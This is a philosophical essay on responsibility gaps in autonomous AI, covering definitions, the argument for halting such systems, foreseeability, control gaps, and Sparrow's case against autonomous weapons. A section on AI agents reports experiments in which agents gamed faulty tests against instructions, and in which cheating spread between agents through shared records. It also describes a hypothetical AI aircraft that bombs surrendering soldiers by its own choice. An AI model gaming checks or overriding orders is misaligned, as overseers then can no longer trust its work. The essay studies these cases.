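# How serious are responsibility gaps in autonomous AI? The arguments for a halt and the arguments against alarm

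## What a responsibility gap is, and what makes one serious

A responsibility gap occurs when someone should, intuitively, be responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in a 2004 essay on machines that learn. He argued that people cannot predict or fully control such machines, so when one causes harm, there may be no one who can fairly be blamed. In his view, society therefore has to choose between giving up the machines and living with the gap. Philosophers soon applied the idea to autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and medical software. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises the same choice for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

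Writers disagree about how serious responsibility gaps are. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Tigard notes that the most pessimistic want a "drastic scaling-back or complete moratorium" on AI systems, while the optimists think they can bridge the gap. Tigard himself thinks there is no gap to bridge. Part of the disagreement is over what the word "responsible" means.

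### Control, knowledge and four kinds of responsibility

Most philosophers accept two conditions on moral responsibility. The control condition requires that a person had enough control over what happened. The knowledge condition, often called the epistemic condition, requires that the person knew, or could reasonably have known, what might happen. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) illustrates the point with a driver whose car loses a wheel. If the car then knocks down a pedestrian, the driver is blameless provided that she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault.

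*Artificial intelligence in health care* qualifies both conditions in its wording. Loss of control excuses someone only if it does not come from recklessness, and ignorance excuses them only if it does not come from negligence. A driver who had heard the wheel rattling for a week and kept driving, for example, has no excuse.

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, describe a driver who knows she has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She controls nothing at the moment of the crash, but they hold her responsible because she knew the risk and chose to take it. They conclude that responsibility does not require control over a course of events once it is under way. A milder reading is that she did have control earlier, when she decided to drive. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, treat a drunk person's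 misdeeds this way and speak of indirect blame. On either reading, showing that nobody could have stopped a machine when it caused harm is not enough to establish a responsibility gap.

The driver who ignored the rattle is responsible in several senses, which much of this literature separates using distinctions borrowed from the philosopher David Shoemaker. Attributability means that her act reflects on her character, since it shows how little she cared about other people's safety. Answerability means that the pedestrian can ask her why she kept driving, and she owes him an answer. Accountability means that he may resent her, and others may blame or punish her. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished, which can exist without moral blame. Under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, even the careful driver might have to pay the pedestrian's hospital bill.

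A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. The careful driver deserves no blame, but she might still owe the pedestrian an account of what happened, and perhaps an apology. Finding someone who is responsible in one sense therefore does not settle who is responsible in the others. This matters most with liability, because a legislature can always name somebody who must pay, but doing so does not make that person blameworthy.

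### Two definitions and three cases

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, found no definition of a responsibility gap in the literature that gave necessary and sufficient conditions, and supplied one. A gap arises if and only if

1. a merely minimal agent does something,
2. no one is responsible for it, and
3. had a human person done the same thing, that person would be responsible for it.

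A minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for what it does. This standard is lower than it may seem. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) takes a theory that defines mental states by their causal role in a system and applies it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program has internal states that track the position on the board, other states that push it towards winning, and a capacity to combine the two into moves. On that theory, these features are enough to make it an agent. Moral agency requires more, and psychologically normal adults have it, while small children, animals and (by common assumption) present machines do not.

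In Himmelreich's example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone misidentifies a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender, and bombs them. If a human had made that decision, that person would normally be responsible.

The rival definition, from Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, treats a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility people feel is due and the responsibility they can assign under a theory. It has two conditions. First, it must seem fitting to hold one or more people to account for something to a certain degree. Second, either there is no one it is fitting to hold to account, or there are candidates but none is accountable to that degree. Da Silva (2024) quotes these conditions and builds on them in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the field.

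A landslide that buries a house creates no responsibility gap on either definition. It fails Himmelreich's first condition because a hillside is not an agent. The mismatch definition needs a little more care, because the owner of the house may well want someone to blame. Da Silva discusses a storm in which everybody took all reasonable precautions, and answers that the intuition behind a gap has to be robust and, plausibly, justified, so wanting someone to blame is not enough. That seems right, but it means that applying the mismatch definition requires first deciding which feelings about blame should count, and much of the later dispute is about that decision.

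If a human driver crashes because he ran a red light, he is responsible, so there is no responsibility gap. If he crashes because a wheel came off and that was nobody's fault, nobody is responsible, but there is still no gap. The crash was an accident, and once people know the facts, they have no good reason to demand that someone be held responsible.

Whether a crash involving a driverless car creates a responsibility gap depends on the details. Suppose that the car hits a pedestrian whom an attentive human driver would have avoided, and that no designer, owner or passenger could have predicted or prevented the error. This case meets all three of Himmelreich's conditions, as well as those of the mismatch view. Suppose instead that the pedestrian leapt out from behind a van, so that no human driver could have braked in time. A human driver would then have been blameless too, so the third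 condition fails and the crash is an accident, like the lost wheel. Or suppose that the manufacturer had cut a corner in testing, and that this minor carelessness led to the death. Under Himmelreich's definition, there is no gap if the manufacturer is at all responsible for the death. Under the mismatch definition, there may still be one, because the manufacturer could deserve much less blame than a death seems to call for. Partial shortfalls like this are likely to be more common than cases in which nobody is to blame, so counting them as gaps greatly increases the number of gaps.

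Neither definition is perfect. Himmelreich admits in a note that his picks out too much, since animals are minimal agents too. A dog that breaks a vase can satisfy all three conditions, yet nobody thinks this raises a moral problem. This led him to wonder whether gaps are problematic in themselves. Da Silva points out that the mismatch conditions seem necessary but not sufficient, so a case could meet them and still not be a gap.

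Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. On the definition they examine, a gap exists when an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting and no human being can be blamed for it. It is hard to see how blame could be fitting when there is nobody whom it fits. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, calls the current concept "defective" and would replace it with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. A control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed, regardless of who is to blame. The proposal may appeal to people who design or oversee machines, because they can work on both problems. But it no longer addresses Matthias's worry, which was about harms that have no culprit, rather than harms whose culprit is hidden. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate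 the difference with a piece of chewing gum on the pavement. The person who steps in it will never learn who dropped it, but somebody did and is responsible.

The opening definition partly avoids the charge of incoherence by including the word "intuitively". It is coherent to say that a harm seems to call for a responsible person and that nobody qualifies. A definition should leave open whether the harm really does call for one.

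### Four gaps, and the problem of many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the debate has looked at too narrow a problem. They distinguish four gaps:

- In a culpability gap, nobody can legitimately blame any human being for a harm. Their example is an avoidable road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
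- In a moral accountability gap, people become less able to make sense of what they do and explain it to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient how the software arrived at a diagnosis.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency. Private contractors who ran digital welfare systems for some US states, for instance, could not or would not say why the systems had made mistakes.
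- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design, manage or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm in the first place. One case is a manager who sincerely believes that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on technology for crisis management, adopts the classification in full, but the terms can be confusing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" to mean a duty to explain oneself, which Shoemaker calls answerability. Only their culpability gap concerns accountability in the sense of being open to blame.

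Da Silva doubts that the four gaps belong together, because a remedy for one can do nothing for another. Software that explains its outputs might give citizens the reasons they are owed and still leave nobody to blame for a wrongful decision. This is a good objection when judging calls for a halt, because Matthias's dilemma is about culpability. Better explanations, public scrutiny and training could do much to close the other three gaps, and a society that can supply these has little reason to ban the machines because of those gaps.

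Culpability gaps also existed before learning machines. Political theorists have long discussed the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible. A standard case is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly two hundred people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the ship was already unstable.

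Lauwaert and Oimann say the ferry disaster is not a responsibility gap, because several people were responsible and the difficulty is working out who was responsible for what and how much. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Da Silva quotes, uses the same disaster to introduce gaps, because the courts could not find any individual who was seriously enough at fault. The two readings differ on whether everyone's shares of the blame, if they could be measured, would together match the harm. If they would, the ferry is only a problem of many hands, but if they would fall short, there is a gap as well.

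Responsibility gaps can arise even in small groups. Da Silva recounts another of Pettit's cases, in which a three-person committee at an employee-owned firm will cut pay to fund safety measures only if a majority votes yes on each of three separate issues. If each member votes no on a different issue, every issue passes by two votes to one and the pay cut goes through, although every member opposed it, having rejected one of the requirements. An employee who feels wronged by the cut can complain to any of the three members, but each can point to their no vote as evidence that they opposed it.

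Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed gap in AI reduces to the older problems of many hands and collective agency. If so, AI is a poor reason for special alarm, since societies have long put up with companies and committees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that the culpability gap is not new, but they hold that machine learning adds to it, because opaque systems make it harder for each individual to satisfy the conditions of intention, foresight and control. An opaque system may cause harm that nobody involved could have foreseen even in part, whereas in the older cases each person might have foreseen some of it.

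### What "serious" means

How serious a problem responsibility gaps are depends on whether they occur, how often, how bad each one is, and whether anything can fill them. Somebody could believe that gaps are very rare but dreadful, or that they occur every week but hardly matter. Lauwaert and Oimann deny that loss of control creates a gap, concede that there may be one where nobody could have foreseen the consequences, and argue that even a real gap need not be a moral tragedy.

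Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the usual reasons for thinking responsibility gaps are bad. People who can count on an excuse have less incentive to prevent harm, victims are less likely to get compensation, and people who are angry about a wrong have no legitimate target and may look for a scapegoat. These are mostly claims about consequences, which evidence could support or refute. Da Silva notes that other writers make badness part of the definition, so that a harmless gap would be a contradiction in terms, but this assumes their conclusion instead of arguing for it.

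Filling a gap can also mean two things. It can mean finding a person who was responsible after all, in which case there never was a gap. It can also mean getting somebody to do what a responsible person would have done, such as paying, explaining or apologising. Da Silva stresses that the moral shortfall may then remain while most of its practical effects disappear. How serious that remaining shortfall is depends on whether gaps are bad in themselves or only because of their effects.

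### The argument for a halt

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *what the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) sets out and rejects a version of a numbered argument offered by opponents of autonomous weapons. This version starts from the claim that ethical war requires somebody who can justly bear responsibility for its harms, and it goes directly from the existence of a gap to a prohibition. A general argument that also covers cars and hospitals needs more steps. Here, an autonomous system is a machine that selects its actions without a person approving each one.

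1. Responsibility for a harm requires control and foresight.
2. For some harms by autonomous systems, no person had both.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.

   So there is a responsibility gap.

4. Such a gap is a grave moral defect.
5. Nothing else can make it good.
6. Doing without the systems costs less than the gap.

   So people should not use them.

The first three premises don't quite establish a responsibility gap. They show that nobody is responsible for the harm, but nobody is responsible for a landslide either, and a landslide leaves no such gap. A defender has to add that the harm calls for a responsible person, for instance because a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, dispute both this addition and premise 2. They argue that some of the harms are blameless and that, where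 blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators.

The case of the epileptic driver is one problem for Premise 1. Vallor and Vierkant (2024) raise another in *Find the Gap*, where they call the two conditions "a red herring". They point to findings from the cognitive sciences that people often lack insight into themselves and have only weak control over what they do. If that ruled out responsibility, people would have little of it even when no machines were involved.

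The word "both" in premise 2 is important. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor for the view that coherent accountability needs knowledge and control in the same entity at the same time. An engineer may know how a system tends to fail but be absent when it does, while the operator who could switch it off doesn't know that anything is wrong. Sceptics reply that people have more control than this suggests. Himmelreich argues that a commander who cannot control which target a weapon strikes still controls the risk of a wrongful strike, and Köhler thinks that people are responsible for such systems as they are for other things they use as instruments.

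Few writers dispute premise 3 for today's machines, though Tigard holds that practices of responsibility are flexible enough to include new technological entities.

Other critics dispute premise 4. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller observe that bridges sometimes collapse without anybody being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Da Silva reports that John Danaher goes further and thinks a gap can be desirable when it spares people a tragic choice.

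Champagne and Tonkens argue against premise 5 in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would design systems for meaningful human control, which requires that a system's conduct follow human reasons and trace back to a person who understands it.

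*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* (Friedman, 2024) sorts the responses into three groups: people who doubt that gaps exist, people who accept them without much concern, and people who accept them and are concerned. It divides the last group into optimists, who would fill the gaps by technical, human-centred or hybrid means, and pessimists, who doubt that anyone can. The three groups correspond well to the premises.

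| Position | View of gaps | Premise rejected | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | They do not exist | 1, 2 or 3, or the step to the gap | Himmelreich; Köhler; Tigard; Hindriks and Veluwenkamp |
| Tolerant view | They exist and do little harm, or some good | 4 | Simpson and Müller; Danaher |
| Optimists | They are serious, and people can fill them | 5 | Champagne and Tonkens; Santoni de Sio and Mecacci |
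| Pessimists | They are serous, and nothing can fill them | None of 1 to 5 | Matthias; Robert Sparrow, on weapons |

Commentators disagree about which row some philosophers belong in. Da Silva counts Peter Königs among those who deny that AI creates gaps, while Champagne (2025) reads him as granting that gaps sometimes occur but denying that they are a problem.

The table has no row for premise 6, the claim about costs, because Friedman's groups do not depend on it. Tigard's pessimists want a moratorium, but a pessimist in Friedman's sense does not have to. Someone can believe that gaps are serious and cannot be fixed, and still want to keep a system that detects cancers doctors miss. Sparrow called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons, and it is easier to argue for doing without those.

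## Whether people lose the control and foresight that responsibility needs

Premise 2 of the argument for a halt is that, for some harms caused by autonomous systems, no person had both control and foresight. The case for it goes back to *The responsibility gap*, where Matthias began with ordinary machines and asked how responsibility for them passes from maker to user.

His answer was the operating manual, which sets out what a machine will do in normal use. Someone who uses the machine according to the manual can predict what will happen, so she takes over responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the maker. Often common knowledge serves as the manual. Everybody knows how candles behave, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

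Machines that learn while in use break this arrangement. Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. The manual gives the operator this control by describing how the machine will behave.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour after it leaves the factory, in response to its surroundings.
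4. So no manual can describe its behaviour in advance, and the operator never gains control.
5. The maker has lost control too. The machine's errors are not defects that the maker could have removed, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.
6. So it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those errors.

The argument depends mainly on step 5. In a conventional program, every error is the programmer's mistake, and the programmer can find and fix it. Matthias contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. The designer of a lift system that learns this way may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the shortest possible, but the system will still make mistakes while it learns, and the designer has to allow them.

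In one of his examples, a lift like this strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and it runs into a small child. In a third, a Mars rover learns to judge terrain from its own video images and drives into a hole.

The rover example is puzzling because Matthias pairs it with a rover that doesn't learn. A technician on Earth steers that rover through a sandstorm, with a radio delay of twenty minutes, and it too falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and Matthias finds this unremarkable, since society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. The learning rover may be worse because of scale, since he expected learning machines to spread into all areas of modern life. It may also be worse because it picked its own route, and a human driver who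 carelessly picked the same route would have been responsible. Himmelreich's later definition builds on this second idea, but Matthias does not state it explicitly.

He did not ask for a moratorium either. He called giving up such machines "not a realistic option", because he thought tasks like traffic control and automated diagnosis were too complex for simpler programs. He claimed only that traditional concepts could not bridge the gap, and he wanted a new way of handling it in moral practice and legislation. So the person who named the problem rejected premise 6, the claim that doing without the machines would be less bad than the gap. In a 2023 Irish Times interview, *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, he said the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss", but also that AI "is not our main problem". He was more worried about large companies and rich people who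 escape responsibility without the aid of machines.

### The lung-cancer classifier

Matthias's medical example is the best test of his argument because he says most there about who decided what. In the example, a neural network learns to recognise cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Clinics use it where they have no experienced pathologist, for instance in poor rural areas. Its designers have made it report cancer whenever the result is uncertain, which makes missed cancers very unlikely but increases the number of false alarms.

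Suppose a healthy woman is diagnosed with cancer. She borrows money for treatment, stops working and spends a month expecting to die. Who is responsible?

The clinic has the machine because its staff cannot read the slide themselves. An expert could check every result, but Matthias points out that a clinic with an expert would not need the program. He also clears the programmer of responsibility, because no classifier is free of error and the programmer did the best he could by moving the errors to where they do less damage. This holds, he adds, only if people clearly knew the program's limits beforehand. In a footnote, he attributes the decision to society as a whole, which chose a risky technology because it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks.

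This is a weaker example of a responsibility gap than it looks, because it doesn't require the program to keep learning in the clinic. If the program had stopped learning before release, its manual could give the rate of false alarms. The manual would work much like a candle's, except that it would include a probability.

When the designers chose between two kinds of error, they knew that the choice would harm some healthy people, so it is also odd to say that nobody foresaw the harm. They didn't know that this woman would be one of those people. Whether the case leaves a responsibility gap therefore depends on whether that kind of ignorance excuses them.

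### Foreseeing a kind of harm

If the classifier wrongly reports cancer once in every 10,000 readings of healthy tissue, and clinics run it on a million healthy patients, the expected number of false alarms is 100. If the errors are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130, and the probability of no false alarms is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The maker can therefore foresee with near certainty that false alarms will happen, but it can hardly foresee which patients will get them, because all it can say about any one healthy patient is that the chance is 0.01%.

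Matthias considered this reply and dismissed it in another footnote. A statistical fact, such as that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, is no guarantee against errors, so he thought it "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". But responsibility does not require a guarantee. Someone who drops bricks from a motorway bridge does not know which car she will hit, or whether she will hit one, but she is plainly to blame if somebody dies. She meets the knowledge condition, which requires that a person could reasonably have known what might happen.

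Matthias is right about a related point, though. Someone who knows how often an action will cause harm can foresee that harm, but isn't necessarily to blame for it, because the risk may have been worth taking. The woman on the bridge is to blame because she had no good reason to expose anyone to that risk. A vaccine manufacturer may know just as surely that a few patients will react badly, and deserve no blame when they do.

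Whether a harm is foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. It is easy to foresee that a learning machine will at some point do something unwanted, but this is true of most machines and doesn't help the designer decide what to change. It is nearly impossible to foresee that a robot dog will start galloping to save its battery and knock over a child. Between these extremes, a designer can foresee that a heavy robot which can change its gait may move fast near children, and can limit its speed. A fair test of negligence would describe the harm at a level where a precaution was available. By that test the maker of the dog looks careless, and Matthias's question about whether its gallop was "unforeseeable" has a less troubling answer than he suggests.

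Some errors will fail the test because they belong to a category nobody had thought of. These errors are the best candidates for premise 2. Their number should fall as people gain experience with a kind of machine, and rise again whenever a new kind arrives.

### Blame for releasing the machine

Even if nobody controlled what the machine did, somebody decided to release it. If they knew it was unpredictable, they chose to expose others to that risk, much as the epileptic driver did when she got into her car.

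Matthias grants part of this when he says that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning lift if the manual does not properly warn of the dangers. He then calls this "a different point" and adds that there might have been no safer system to sell. The lack of an alternative bears on whether the sale was reasonable, but it is hard to see why the manufacturer's responsibility is a different point. If the question is whether anyone is to blame for the executive's missed meeting, a manufacturer who hid the risk is an obvious answer.

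The reply also covers a case that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks consider, in which someone deliberately arranges for an artificial agent to do wrong so that no one can blame a human for it. We can still blame that person for making the arrangement.

It works less well for people who took a reasonable risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare the drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident without being negligent, perhaps because the sun was in her eyes. She isn't to blame, and they conclude that a blameless accident, however terrible, falls within the range of acceptable risk. The same applies to the classifier. If the alternative was no diagnosis at all, and the designers tested the program carefully and warned the clinics about false alarms, then what happened to the healthy patient was also a blameless accident.

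But suppose her slide was an easy one that any attentive pathologist would have read correctly. A pathologist who misread it through carelessness would be to blame. The program misread it, but using the program was still right because it saves many more people than it harms. Nobody can be blamed for releasing it, since there was nothing wrong with the release. The case fits Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap exactly.

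Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that the comparison with a pathologist is a mistake. On their view, a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and no one thinks that something is missing when nobody blames a child. That is a fair point about the machine, but the classifier, unlike a child who hurts someone, is doing a pathologist's job, and patients used to have somebody they could blame when that job was done badly. They now lose a legitimate target for resentment. Someone can still explain the error to the woman, apologise and compensate her, and Peter Königs is among those who doubt that lacking a target for resentment is much of a problem.

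A careless release can also leave some blame that nobody deserves. The manufacturer who cut a corner in testing, for example, deserved less blame than a death seems to call for. If the decision to accept the risk really belonged to society as a whole, as Matthias thought, the shortfall could be even larger, because each citizen's share of the decision is tiny.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the search for missing blame distracts from the more urgent problem of missing control. They say an agent has a control gap when its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Present machines lack this ability, but engineers can build a car that brakes for pedestrians as if it cared about them.

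The amount of control an agent needs depends on risk. On one account, an agent has a control gap exactly when it exposes others to a risk that is morally unacceptable for an agent of its kind. A drunk driver has a control gap from the moment he starts the engine, even if he gets home without hitting anybody. A self-driving car whose makers never trained it for snow has one even in July, when there is no snow on the road.

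They add a "duty of moral control", which falls on the people who make a machine's operation possible, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. It requires these people to prevent or close control gaps, either by increasing control or by reducing how much the machine needs. To increase control, they could in principle build a machine that is a moral agent or, more realistically, let human operators understand it and step in. To reduce the need for control, they could add safety barriers or restrict where the machine operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. If they neglect the duty, they are directly to blame for the control gap and indirectly to blame for the resulting harm.

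Some critics read this proposal as permitting any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject this reading because the standard for machines may be higher. People may forgive someone for flaws that come with being human, but they need not forgive the same flaws in a machine that could have been free of them.

The idea of a control gap is more useful to regulators than that of a responsibility gap, because they can look for a control gap before anyone is hurt. It is weaker as a refutation of Matthias, because Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assume that wherever a machine has a control gap, the people behind it must have failed in their duty. But a machine could pose an unacceptable risk that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed. Its makers would then have done all that anyone could ask of them, and no one would be to blame for the harm. Whether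 that happens often is partly an empirical question about how predictable the machines are.

### How predictable AI agents are now

AI agents raise this question most sharply today. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are improving quickly at the skills that AI research needs, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. Users will probably find it harder to foresee what a model will do if specialists have more trouble measuring its abilities.

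Agents are also working for longer without supervision. According to CFA UK's post *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which reproduces findings by the AI company Anthropic, the longest runs of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Experienced users more often let the agent act without step-by-step approval than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic thinks its models could already work with more autonomy than users give them.

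A program that can take an action every few seconds can take hundreds in forty-five minutes. Someone who reads the result at the end has no control over the individual steps and often doesn't know what they were. On this point, the trend supports Matthias's prediction that machines would become too fast and too well informed for people to supervise as they worked.

People also know more than they used to about the kinds of mistake agents make. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. A manager who gives an agent such a coding task and doesn't check the result can hardly claim to be surprised when it is wrong. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, goes further and argues that chatbots'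 falsehoods and flattery are predictable results of how companies build them.

Misconduct is harder to predict than plain failure. The best evidence on this comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

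When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. A company that tested its agents one at a time and then set a thousand of them to work in teams would expect about 70 to cheat, but more than 900 could do so if they all saw an accepted cheat.

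This finding weakens the simple version of the reply to Matthias. The calculation about the classifier assumed a stable error rate and independent errors, and Vaid's agents had neither. Training had fixed the agents' internal settings before the experiments began, so they were not learning machines in Matthias's sense. But their behaviour still depended heavily on their surroundings, and Matthias thought this dependence would take control away from programmers.

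The same experiments show how much the people who set up a team can control. When a single cheater was present and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. Telling lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. The choice of model mattered even more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

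Checking the work afterwards was less effective. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record still cheated.

Each of Vaid's tasks was a narrow programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the largest networks, the habit did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. There are signs elsewhere, however, that cheating can spread between agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that found a way to fool the software grading their mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents came across the fraudulent ones. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also describes unwanted behaviour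 spreading through a group of agents, but cautions that the strength of the effect is not yet clear.

Pessimists think the evidence supports the part of premise 2 about control. Agents take more steps that no person sees, and a rate measured in one setting may be badly wrong in another. If a developer tested agents one at a time, in good faith, before anyone had reason to suspect that cheating spreads, the developer might have been blameless for what a team of them then did.

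That excuse no longer works now that a warning has been published. Anyone who lets agents copy from a shared record without first testing them as a team is ignoring that warning, and is to blame if the agents then cheat in a way that hurts someone. This supports the sceptics, at least where someone can identify who was running the agents. Their argument also requires the warning to apply to the system in question, and Vaid's results differed so much between models that a company that replaces one model with another has to run the tests again.

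## Sparrow's argument that autonomous weapons cannot be used justly

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, but Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that sufficiently autonomous weapons cannot be used justly. He held that nobody can fight justly with a weapon if no one is responsible for the deaths it causes, and that no one would be responsible for the deaths these weapons cause. His argument mainly supports premise 4 of the argument for a halt, that a responsibility gap is a grave moral defect, by giving reasons why it would be one in war.

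In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. The AI makes no targeting error, and its orders are clear. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers, or it may have wanted revenge for robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. The aircraft is more like a criminal soldier than a faulty weapon, unlike Himmelreich's drone, which bombed surrendering soldiers by mistake.

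### The programmer, the commander and the machine

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. More importantly, he agrees with Matthias that programmers cannot predict or control a machine that learns from experience. He compares blaming them for its choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

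Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and she answers for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that this may be good enough if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can fully predict it. But he finds it a peculiar way to treat a "smart" weapon, which is supposed to be more accurate than an ordinary one. Unlike an ordinary weapon, it chooses its own targets, so the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and blaming her becomes less fair the more the weapon really chooses for itself.

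This is the weakest step in the argument. On this account, a more autonomous weapon is one that "could" attack the wrong target in a sense that has little to do with how likely it is to do so, and Sparrow admits that this sense must remain "somewhat mysterious". If a weapon could disobey but practically never does, it is not obvious why an officer should find it harder to answer for that weapon than for a shell that practically never misses.

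The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that an agent can be morally responsible only if it makes sense to punish or reward it, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved people as human suffering does. If it later turned out to be innocent, they would have to feel they had seriously wronged it. Such a machine would be a full moral person, and there would be no point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers, because its death would matter as much as theirs. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes a different view of punishment, but the claim that today's machines are not responsible does not depend on which view is right.

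Sparrow argues that a machine could be independent enough to clear its commander of blame and still be unable to bear any itself. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but who are too young to understand the moral significance of what they do. Unreliability is not the problem, since sending a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular person than dropping a bomb from a great height. Sparrow expects machines to reach the same position, and he finds it hard to imagine them leaving it, because they would first have to become moral persons.

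An army could hold the officer responsible anyway. But unless she volunteers to take responsibility, as Champagne and Tonkens propose, the army might then punish her for something she could not control. Using the weapon would therefore be unfair either to its victims or to her.

### Why a just war needs someone responsible

Just war theory concerns when it is right to go to war and how to fight justly. Its rules for fighting, known as *jus in bello*, include the requirement that soldiers distinguish combatants from civilians. For Sparrow, a basic condition of fighting justly is that someone can be morally and legally responsible for the deaths.

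Sparrow defends this partly by appeal to respect. People owe an enemy at least someone who accepts responsibility for the decision to kill him, or who is capable of bearing it. Otherwise they treat him "like vermin". The enemy's relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why he died. Finally, the rules of war have to apply to somebody. Nobody can prosecute a war crime without a defendant, and Sparrow expects disastrous effects on how armies fight if prosecutions become impossible.

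These reasons call for different kinds of responsibility. Respect and the relatives' claim are largely about answerability. An officer can admit that she sent the weapon, explain why and apologise, even if she is not to blame for what it did. Her explanation would be incomplete, though, because her reasons for launching the weapon would not explain why it bombed men who had surrendered. Prosecution requires accountability, or at least legal liability. But if machines seldom committed such acts, and courts punished officers who launched them carelessly, the rules of war could still largely serve their purpose.

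### Human approval of each attack

Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he doubts that this remedy would last. Combat is getting faster, and pilots may soon have too little time to react in the air. The radio link between a weapon and its operator is also easy to jam. Weapons that don't need approval will therefore tend to beat those that do, and once one country has them, others will want them too.

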